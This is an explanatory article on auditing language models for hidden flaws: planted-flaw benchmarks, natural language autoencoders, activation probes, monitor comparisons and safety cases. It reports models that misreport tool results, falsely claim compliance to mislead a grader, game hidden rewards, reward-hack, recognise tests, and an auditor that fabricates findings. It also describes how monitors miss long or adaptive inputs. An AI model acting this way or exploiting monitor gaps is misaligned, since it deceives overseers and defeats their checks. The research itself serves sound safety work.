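Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the *tool-to-agent gap*. A tool may produce good evidence that the agent then doesn't use. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-continuation tool, the agent never tried it. Tools can also distract the agent. When the team altered activations to make models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent pursued these false admissions, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

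It is also easier to recognise evidence for a known flaw than to guess the flaw from the evidence. Someone who already knows that a model writes code to fit the tests will immediately notice a feature about programming formats, while an auditor who doesn't know this will see it as one plausible label among many. Researchers who return to a catalogue after identifying the flaw are therefore likely to overestimate how useful it would have been beforehand.

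AuditBench allows ten guesses, so an agent can succeed while making nine false accusations, whereas a real auditor would have to choose between the guesses. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that false accusations can become a serious problem when auditors are trained models. They first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings looked, and then for identifying a planted flaw, but it learned to fabricate alarming findings or report conclusions it hadn't established. They later had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and made half of the training targets models with no planted flaw. The second change was necessary to keep false alarms rare. Tests of feature evidence should also include models with no planted flaw, because a catalogue with thousands of suggestive labels would give a badly trained auditor plenty of material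 for false accusations.

Even the list of behaviours used to score an audit may be incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their first set of models for behaviour they hadn't planted. In about a fifth of the audit transcripts they sampled, the model finished its answer and then invented a reply from the user. An auditor who had reported this real behaviour would have received no credit. They traced the problem to an error in one of the two kinds of training against confession, corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

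### How the planting method affects the audit

How researchers plant a flaw can affect an audit as much as the choice of tool. Half of the AuditBench models were trained on 40,000 documents describing the flaw, much as in the reward-model experiment. The other half were trained on 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. To discourage confession, the team either trained models only on good answers or used a method called KTO, which also trains them on confessions as examples to avoid.

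The agents' average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 percent on the easiest kind of model, trained on documents and then only on good answers, and 22.2 percent on the hardest kind, trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the hardest kind, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over just talking to the model, and nine of the 12 lowered it.

Tools that read or alter a model's internals followed the same pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest kind of model, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on the two kinds trained with KTO. A laboratory that tested its catalogue only on document-trained models could easily conclude that the catalogue was ready for use.

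A plausible reason documents make audits easier is that a model trained on descriptions of its own flaw has learned the words for it, and those words can appear in its text or among its active features. A model trained only to perform the behaviour may not have learned any such description. Flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training may be more like this second case. But even in the second case, the planted behaviour came from a short period of training on one subject, which earlier research suggests leaves unusually clear traces in the activations.

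Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after retraining, so they didn't have to match features between two SAEs. They studied model organisms with three kinds of flaw: backdoors; *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely; and *subliminal learning*, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the data seem unrelated to it. They identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that work from the weights, without needing a prompt that triggers the flaw.

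They also found that this kind of training reuses functions that neurons acquired during pretraining. If that is generally true, labels from the original model should remain useful after a change, which is somewhat reassuring about the SAE in AuditBench. But the method needs a copy of the model from before the change, which a developer will usually have but an outside auditor may not. The method also can't isolate a flaw that was already present in the earlier copy.

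Shone and Dunlap applied the same comparison to public models whose makers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A behavioural test could have missed this, because a model may give the same wrong answers in either case.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). Its method replaces the SAE's list of feature strengths with a passage of ordinary text and has no fixed catalogue.

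A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h and writes a description of it, z. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation:

h → z → ĥ

Training aims to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², as in an SAE. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training on pairs of descriptions and activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards. The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

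FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to make sense to a person, so the two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did become garbled. To prevent this, the team first trained both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text before each activation. The team then tested the finished NLAs for a code by paraphrasing descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their paragraphs. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

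The summaries may also have influenced the results because the instructions asked Opus to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" as it read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. If descriptions read like a report of the model's thoughts, that style may come partly from the summaries.

An NLA's output also includes invented details. For a text about Korean royal records, the output included a historical source that the text didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. The team could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which can be checked against it. It is unclear whether claims about what the model believes are equally reliable.

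### The same planted objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the model with the planted reward-model objective, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. In earlier work, agents could solve this audit with an SAE trained on the model's own data, which included the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text without them. For the new study, the team therefore trained both an SAE and an NLA on general text without those documents.

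Agents with the NLA sometimes discovered the hidden objective even when they couldn't search the training data. Typically, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and applied the NLA to the answer. Some of the resulting descriptions presented the behaviour as an example of known reward-model bias. The SAE did not reliably help in any setting. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

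This is an advantage over the catalogue, with two qualifications. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under audit, so it had already learned the content of the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that a verbaliser could draw inferences that go beyond the activation. It might therefore have supplied the link to reward models from what it had learned rather than from the activation. This is a problem mainly for an auditor who wants to know what the model was representing when it wrote the recipe, rather than what it has learned.

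Even without a fixed catalogue, the result also depended on the researcher's choice of layer. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from an NLA trained two thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not reward models.

When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents, the NLA gave no benefit. The agents usually searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

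### What NLAs surfaced in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The auditors had no known correct answers to check their findings against, so the weight of each finding depends on the other evidence for it.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", as though the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. Researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

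This is the best-supported case because the hypothesis made a specific prediction that could have been wrong. Once the researchers found the faulty data, the case no longer depended on whether the NLA had described the activations correctly.

In another case, testers asked Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a rigged code execution tool. The correct answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

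The researchers checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model called the tool, and it influenced the answer more than the feature for 92 from the tool's result. Here the SAE features served as confirming evidence, but they supported the account of how the model reached 491 much more directly than the suggestion that it knew it was misreporting.

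In the third case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activation at a single token increased odd answers more effectively than adding a random vector.

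The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it can't have worked simply by promoting the word "odd". Its success is therefore good evidence that the description had captured something the model used. But the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

A similar finding about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, has less support. The model had been told not to use macros (reusable pieces of code) but used one, and added a line to its script claiming that it hadn't. The NLA descriptions described this as a trick to mislead a grader. The false line is observed behaviour, so it doesn't depend on the descriptions being accurate. The experiment with odd numbers makes the descriptions' interpretation more plausible, but it tested a different model on a different task.

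### Measuring a belief that nobody can observe

The same study used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, since recognising a test could make a model behave better than usual. The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each conversation, generated a description for each, and counted the model as aware of the test in that conversation if any description clearly referred to an evaluation.

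This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 sets of test conversations, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance. In another experiment, adding a direction associated with being tested raised measured awareness, and subtracting the direction lowered it.

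These results suggest that the measure responds to whatever makes the model suspect a test, but they don't establish how often the model suspects one. One evaluation tests whether the model resorts to blackmail after discovering that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. In that evaluation, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model expressed it in writing. Fifty tokens are a small sample of an answer with thousands, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

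### Why case reports cannot give a miss rate

If an audit finds f of a model's N real flaws, its miss rate is

1 − f/N

Every model in AuditBench has one known planted flaw, so researchers can count how often an audit misses it. Nobody knows how many flaws a released model has, and researchers tend to write up the cases in which a tool found something. Readers therefore can't tell from the reports on Opus 4.6 how many other problems the audit missed.

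The miss rate for planted flaws can't be assumed to hold for flaws that arise by accident. The average rate in AuditBench ranged from about 49 to 78 percent depending only on how the researchers trained the models, and nobody knows which kind of training best imitates accidental flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. The evaluation with the engineer is a rare case where misses in a released model were visible, because the model had written down its suspicion.

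The missing figure matters less when investigators begin with an incident. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts significant effort into finding the causes of real misbehaviour, including cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators already know something went wrong, so a misleading feature slows them down but can't lead them to conclude that nothing happened. Case reports are good evidence that feature catalogues and NLAs can help with such investigations.

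### A record for feature 4217

In the audits that succeeded, features or descriptions gave researchers an idea of where to look. The convincing evidence then came from the model's behaviour, its training data or an intervention. An auditor can record what prompted the search separately from the evidence for the finding, so that the finding doesn't depend on the wording or number of a catalogue entry.

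For the invented assistant that may be trying to please its grader, the record could look like this. All the values are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A three-dimensional subspace affects how far the assistant tailors answers to its grader |
| Model version | Release candidate 3, with a checksum of its weights |
| Location | Residual stream after layer 20, at every token of the answer |
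| Stored numbers | The encoder and decoder directions of feature 4217, its offset, and three directions that span the subspace |
| Triggering inputs | 200 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether an article attributes a preference to graders or to mathematicians |
| Normal behaviour | The assistant follows the preference in 38% of the grader prompts and 9% of the others, a gap of 29 points |
| Intervention | Removing the subspace reduces the gap to 11 points |
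| Random control | With 100 random subspaces of three dimensions, the gap stays between 28 and 30 points |
| Matched control | With 20 unrelated subspaces that carry as much of the activation, it stays between 25 and 30 points |
| Confirming methods | A search of the training data finds answers that the grader overrated; neurons that changed during reinforcement learning write to the same subspace |
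| Failed checks | No effect on coding tasks; an SAE with a new seed has no matching feature |
| Labels so far | "Pleasing the grader"; "deferential tone" |

The prompt pairs follow the news-article test in the reward-model experiment. They measure the behaviour without using any feature, so another auditor can repeat that part without access to the SAE.

The matched control is needed because a random subspace usually contains too little of the activation for a fair comparison. On average, a random k-dimensional subspace contains k/n of the squared length of an n-dimensional activation. For three dimensions out of 4,096, that is about 0.07 percent. A subspace that an auditor finds through active features may contain 2 percent, about 27 times as much. Removing it could disturb the model simply because it takes away more, so the auditor should also remove unrelated subspaces that contain a similar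 share.

When an intervention adds a direction instead of removing one, a random direction of the same length is a fairer comparison. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adding a direction from a published method for detecting backdoored models. It worked no better than random directions. A direction based on the trigger did better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers, so the auditor of the assistant should read some of those answers as well as compare percentages.

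Failed checks belong in the record because they limit the claim. In this example, the auditor has evidence about ordinary conversations but none about coding. The missing match in the new SAE is a weaker objection, since features often fail to recur and the intervention doesn't depend on the new catalogue. A different subspace found with the new SAE would be more worrying if removing it had an equally large effect. The auditor would then have to test whether the two subspaces overlap or whether the tendency depends on both.

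If a colleague later rewords the label, only the last line of the record changes. If the company trains the assistant further, the stored directions may no longer mean the same thing, so the auditor has to repeat the measurements on the new version. If removing the old subspace now has no effect, the auditor can use the prompts about graders and mathematicians to check whether the assistant still tailors its answers. If the gap is still 29 points, the tendency remains and the auditor needs to find where it now lies in the network. If the gap has disappeared, further training may have removed the tendency, or the assistant may have learned to recognise the prompts as a test. New prompts in a different format would help to distinguish between these explanations.

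## Monitors that read a model's internal activations

An auditor can spend weeks confirming a lead, but a monitor has to either flag or pass every conversation, so its users need to know beforehand how often it will be right.

One reason to monitor activations is that a model's text may reveal less in future. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

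Cost is another reason to monitor activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second, equally capable language model read every conversation could double the cost of running the first. A monitor that reads the first model's activations adds very little cost, because the model computes them anyway.

### Three designs

The simplest monitors of this kind all do the same arithmetic. They multiply each number in an activation h by a weight, add the results and an offset b, and raise an alarm if the total passes a threshold τ:

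w·h + b > τ

The designs differ in where the weights w come from.

To build an *alarm on a catalogued feature*, a developer searches an SAE's labels for the behaviour of interest and copies the matching feature's encoder weights and offset. With a standard SAE, the developer could then delete the rest of the catalogue. A TopK SAE selects the k strongest features, so the developer must either keep the whole encoder or use the feature's strength before that selection.

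A *probe* gets its weights from labelled examples, so it doesn't need a catalogue. One simple method subtracts the average activation on harmless examples from the average on harmful ones and uses the difference as w. Another adjusts w and b step by step until the scores separate the two groups as well as possible.

A *neuron detector* uses a few selected neurons. Here h is the list of neuron activations, and w is zero except at those neurons. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automatically written descriptions, and a readout of what each one contributes to the model's output. The selection depends on a catalogue of descriptions, but the neurons themselves are part of the model.

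Researchers can also label a probe. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire used simple artificial code examples to find a direction by the subtraction method, then looked for the internet text that activated the direction most. One passage described computer makers tuning their machines to do well on a speed test. Researchers label SAE features in much the same way, so a probe label based on such text is open to the same doubts.

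### What a new catalogue can change

Suppose the company in the invented example turns feature 4217, "pleasing the grader", into a monitor and stores w, b and τ. A colleague later trains a new SAE and finds no matching feature. If the assistant's weights haven't changed, the same conversation produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, and therefore the same score and alarm. The calculation doesn't use the label or any other catalogue entry. If the monitor caught 85 percent of a set of known bad transcripts before the new SAE existed, it still catches 85 percent of them.

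However, the new catalogue may weaken the reason for trusting the monitor on untested conversations. The label "pleasing the grader" gave reason to expect that the monitor would catch any answer tailored to the grader. If "deferential tone" is the better description, the monitor will probably miss a blunt answer written to score well, and it may raise false alarms about harmless politeness. The company can test both predictions with new transcripts. Similarly, if a larger SAE splits the feature into one for coding and one for conversation, the company should check that the old monitor works in both settings.

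If the assistant is trained further, a monitor's stored weights may no longer measure the same thing, even if every label still looks right. Shone and Dunlap found that retraining reuses the functions of existing neurons, which gives some hope that an old monitor will keep working, but only new tests can show whether it does.

A monitor can also get worse when neither the model nor the catalogue has changed. If users start pasting in long documents or writing in another language, the monitor may perform worse on new transcripts even though its results on old ones stay the same.

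### Probes against SAE features

An alarm on one SAE feature is a linear probe whose weights the SAE learned for another purpose. Training a probe searches all possible directions, including the SAE's, so the trained probe should do at least as well as the feature if it has enough examples that resemble the conversations it will monitor. SAE features could still have an advantage when examples are scarce or when real conversations differ from the training examples. A probe might rely on an accidental clue in its training data, such as the length of the harmful examples, while a classifier limited to a few meaningful features might avoid it.

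In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks to compare SAE features with methods trained directly on labelled activations. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the researchers deliberately kept some that they expected to be hard for probes. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The methods trained directly on activations often did better than SAE features.

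Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data. In March 2025, it published negative results and gave SAE research a lower priority. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the prediction seems to have been largely false. They mention a partial exception, a study in which SAE features made better detectors of personal information, though not on English text alone. They consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but think a researcher who already knows the target should build a dataset for it.

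That reading of the evidence seems right, although better SAEs could change it. Nanda and colleagues think their team lost time by judging SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity, which did not show what SAEs were useful for. They now recommend choosing a measurable task connected to a real safety goal and trying simple methods first. They also warn that a task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only to open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

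Probes have the same weakness. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes need carefully chosen data and detect correlations, which may not involve the variables the model uses. A monitor based on a correlation can still work well, but only while the correlation holds.

### What a catalogue can add

A catalogue can indicate which kind of harm a request involves, whereas a probe for harmful requests gives only one number. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for this approach in *Safe-SAIL*. They trained SAEs on five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, and labelled 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism.

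To find candidates, the team wrote 10,000 pairs of queries. One query in each pair contained a sensitive concept, and the other was as similar as possible without it. Suppose that a feature is active on A of the n queries with the concept and on B of those without it. The team kept the feature if both of these numbers were high enough:

precision = A / (A + B)

recall = A / n

A feature active on 40 of 100 queries with a concept and 10 of 100 without it would have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4. It would rarely activate on queries without the concept but would miss most queries with it, so a monitor would need several such features.

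The labels can also help explain a failure. Weng and colleagues gave the model a request involving the sexual exploitation of a child. In English, features for exploitation and trafficking were active, and the model refused. In Hindi, those features were weaker or inactive, and the model gave a harmful answer. This suggests that the model had not recognised what the Hindi request was about, which would be hard to tell from a single low score. But this is a case study, and the team's evidence is mostly correlational. They changed only some of the features to test their effect.

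The number of safety features found depended heavily on the SAE's settings. Weng and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of the same MLP block, changing only k, the number of features active at a time. They found 366 safety features with k at 20, 1,160 at 200, 775 at 500, 264 at 1,000 and none at 2,000. Reconstruction improved each time k increased, so a developer who chose the SAE with the lowest error would have had no safety features to build a monitor from.

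Features that usually track a concept can still miss an obvious case. In a test on the addresses of 20 adult websites, three features generally followed the model's judgement that a site was pornographic. The model was confident about OnlyFans, but all three features were barely active. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model may have used features they hadn't found, or may associate the site only weakly with explicit content. Their main experiments compare SAEs with one another and don't establish that a monitor built from these features would beat a probe.

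Catalogue entries could also serve as parts of a rule. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that looks for small "cognitive elements" in activations, such as "create content" and "personal information". Security teams could combine these elements into a logical rule for detecting phishing, and share their rules as they already do for malware detection. Such a system depends on its catalogue more than a single alarm does, because retraining the detector for "personal information" could change the behaviour of every rule that used it, and each would need testing again.

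### Detectors without labelled examples

Neuron detectors need no training, which matters when a new threat appears and nobody has collected examples. Shone and Dunlap tested them in open-weight models on harmful text. The detectors generally outperformed searches for keywords or for text of similar meaning, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer could therefore start with neuron detectors, have people check the alarms, and train a probe once there are enough confirmed cases. The developer should also add cases from other sources, or the probe may learn to miss whatever the neurons missed.

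Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of their range, where descriptions of them also predict their behaviour best. This suits a monitor that raises an alarm only above a high threshold, but one that looks for faint signs of a problem would have to use activations that researchers understand less well.

### Probes in production

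Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini products. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

This can happen, for example, when a monitor averages its scores over a whole prompt. Suppose a harmful request of ten tokens scores 5 on each token, all other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is 2 and the monitor raises an alarm. If the same request sits in a document of 1,000 tokens, the average is −0.94 and the monitor misses it. The researchers' new designs instead use the highest score of any single token or of any window of about ten tokens. In this example, the highest score is 5 in both prompts.

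The new probe designs improved results on long prompts, but good performance across different kinds of input also required varied training data. Kramár and colleagues tested this range of performance with long prompts, known jailbreaks and automated attacks that were not in the probes' training data. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

Probes, like SAEs, can vary with the random seed. The researchers trained many probes and kept the ones that did best on separate validation data. With labelled examples, researchers can choose probes this way without first deciding which one has found the "true" direction.

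They also combined the probe with a language model in a *cascade*. The probe's score settles a case when it is very low or very high, and the language model checks the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash checking about 8 percent of cases, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to monitor its own AI agents. According to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes form the bottom layer, with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and people above them. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors. It makes sense to set the probes' threshold low if the upper layers of such a system receive only what the probes flag, because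 a false alarm leads to one more check, while a missed case may never be reviewed.

Goodfire reports that its reward-hacking probes caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning had missed, and that the probes worked well beyond their training data. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so a test by outsiders would be valuable. The result still suggests that the company in the invented example should consider a probe for grader-pleasing instead of relying on feature 4217.

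### Replacing one monitor with another

Suppose the company trains such a probe and tests it alongside the old monitor on 200 transcripts known to be bad. The numbers here are invented.

| | New monitor catches | New monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor catches | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Old monitor misses | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The new monitor catches 88 percent and the old one 85 percent. If the company switched to the new one, it would gain 16 detections and lose 10. Running both catches 186 transcripts (170 + 176 − 160), or 93 percent.

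The difference between the totals is weak evidence that the new monitor is better. The monitors disagree on 26 transcripts, and the new one gets 16 of those right. If each were equally likely to be right in any disagreement, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time. Any pattern in the ten transcripts that only the old monitor gets right may matter more. Losing them is probably tolerable if they are a random mixture, but if all ten are in Hindi, the company would be removing its protection for one group of conversations while its overall score went up.

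Running both monitors also produces more false alarms. Suppose each wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 ordinary conversations, and both flag the same 60. Together they flag 140. If reviewers have time for only 100, the company must raise the thresholds, and the pair may catch fewer than 186 bad transcripts. A fair comparison would set the thresholds so that the pair produces as many false alarms as the single monitor.

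The quality of the test depends on how the company defines a bad transcript. If the company had collected conversations in which feature 4217 was active, the old monitor would catch nearly all of them by construction, and the new one would lose points whenever it disagreed with the old one. The company should instead define bad transcripts by behaviour, for instance as those in which the model changes its answers to suit whatever preference an article attributes to graders. People can then label transcripts without looking at either monitor.

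Developers need to run both monitors on the same transcripts, or a change in the score could come from a change in the test. If they keep choosing whichever monitor does best on a fixed set, they will gradually fit their monitors to its peculiarities, so they should hold some transcripts back for a final check. The set may also favour the old monitor, since developers may know about many of the cases in it only because that monitor found them.

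Running both monitors on live conversations helps to correct this. Reviewers should read the cases where the monitors disagree, plus a random sample where neither raised an alarm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method that illustrates the benefit, although it doesn't read activations directly. Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after responding. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful. That figure excludes any harm that the classifier missed. But self-assessment has run alongside other methods since June and has revealed large-scale misuse that they had not identified. A company that makes such discoveries should put them in a second test set and keep the original unchanged, so that new results remain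 comparable with old ones.

The company should also decide in advance when to repeat the test. It should do so after any further training of the assistant, because the activations may have changed, and after any incident that the monitor missed. It should also repeat the test when the assistant has to handle a new language, a new tool or much longer prompts. A sudden change in the number of alarms is another reason to check, whether the users or the model caused it. If a new catalogue has no match for feature 4217, or labels it differently, the company should write transcripts that test the new interpretation and keep the old monitor running until it has the results.

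## Safety arguments that cite feature evidence

A company can replace a poor monitor fairly easily, but may find it harder to reverse a model's release. Several developers have therefore promised to back release decisions with a safety case or something like one, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). How much a feature catalogue can contribute to a safety case depends on the claim it has to support.

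### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is true or false, such as "the assistant does not mislead users to please its grader". *Evidence*, such as a set of test results, establishes facts. The *argument* is the reasoning that shows why those facts support the claim.

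*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. That argument is also easy to omit when the evidence comes from features. Suppose that no deception feature was active in 100,000 conversations. To conclude that the model did not deceive anyone, a developer must also argue that deception would have activated a feature, that the catalogue contains that feature, and that its label would have let someone recognise it.

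A *defeater* is a reason to doubt one of these steps. Some defeaters, such as a transcript of the model deceiving a user, contradict the claim itself. Others only show that the evidence doesn't support the claim. If the "deception" feature turns out to respond to crime novels, the model may still be honest, but the feature's inactivity is no longer evidence of honesty. A new catalogue usually produces defeaters of this second kind.

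### What different claims ask of a catalogue

The least demanding claim is "we found this problem", which needs only one sound finding, even if the rest of the catalogue is wrong. In the audits described earlier, researchers confirmed such findings from training data or behaviour, and then no longer needed the feature that had prompted the search. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for very capable AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) accept low-confidence methods for debugging failures and for guiding people who probe a model for weaknesses, since both uses aim to generate hypotheses. In a safety case, a confirmed problem normally counts as a defeater of the claim that the model is safe.

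The claim "this intervention reduces the behaviour" needs a causal test and the stored direction or subspace, but not the feature's label or other catalogue entries. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes three common weaknesses in such tests: changing a feature may affect several behaviours at once, the intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may influence the same behaviour. The paper also cites a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text and that did not carry over to ordinary web text. The claim should therefore specify the inputs on which the intervention worked.

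A successful intervention does not establish what a feature means. Lee, Liu and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is biased, but if it detects men, the model is just using the right grammar. Switching the neuron off has the same effect either way, so researchers need sentences about female doctors, or men with other jobs, to tell the explanations apart. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues similarly, about attention heads, that researchers should not assign a component a meaningful role just because removing it changes behaviour.

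The claim "no dangerous feature is present" is much harder to support. It requires a catalogue that contains every dangerous feature, labels that reveal the danger, and test inputs that would activate each feature. Suppose a given dangerous feature has a 90 percent chance of meeting each of these conditions, independently of the others. The search would then find it only about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Nobody has measured these percentages for the unknown flaws of a real model, and the experiments on larger dictionaries give good reason to doubt the 90 percent figure for the catalogue.

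### Where completeness enters published proposals

Shah and colleagues discuss *enumerative safety*, the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features, inspect them for danger and conclude that the model will stay safe even in unfamiliar situations. This requires accurate interpretations and confidence that the method has missed nothing. They consider the idea exciting but probably out of reach with current techniques. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed a more optimistic version of this hope in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), which compares the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model.

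Even with a complete catalogue, an auditor would still have to decide which entries are signs of a bad aim. Advanced chat models probably have many concepts for how their answers affect users and what users believe. Shah and colleagues expect most of these to be harmless or useful, which would make the few malicious ones hard to pick out. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but a model needs some representation of deception just to summarise a detective story.

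Two proposals from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how a safety argument can depend on the premise less visibly. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, Roger Grosse (2024) explored how Anthropic might one day argue that a model capable of catastrophic harm was safe to use. In one sketch, which relied on interpretability, researchers would use an SAE or a similar tool to find "features of high concern", such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these features were active more than a handful of times after release, Anthropic would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

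The safety case depends on what Anthropic concludes when the monitor raises no alarm. The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if every harmful plan would activate a feature on the list. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, asked how anyone would find such features, since they should almost never be active in normal use and an SAE generally learns only features that occur in its data. Researchers could collect activations on transcripts of harmful behaviour, or prompt or alter the model to behave badly. But they would then have to assume that the same features would be active if the model misbehaved on its own.

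Goldowsky-Dill thought features for ordinary lying might be easier. A model can lie harmlessly when it plays a dishonest car salesman, and the same feature might be active when it vouches for code it has sabotaged, though researchers would have to test this. A reply in support of the sketch agreed that finding features of high concern was an open problem and suggested combining features. The alarm might sound when a feature for harmful intent was active and a feature for attributing the thought to a fictional character was not. This could reduce false alarms, but if the fiction feature was wrongly active, the alarm would miss a real plan.

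Grosse's sketch also proposed a better way to test the argument, in which a *red team* would build model organisms that misbehave in particular situations while trying to avoid detection, and a *blue team* would try to catch them. The blue team's record would show how often the search misses deliberately hidden flaws. Grosse judged that none of the three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

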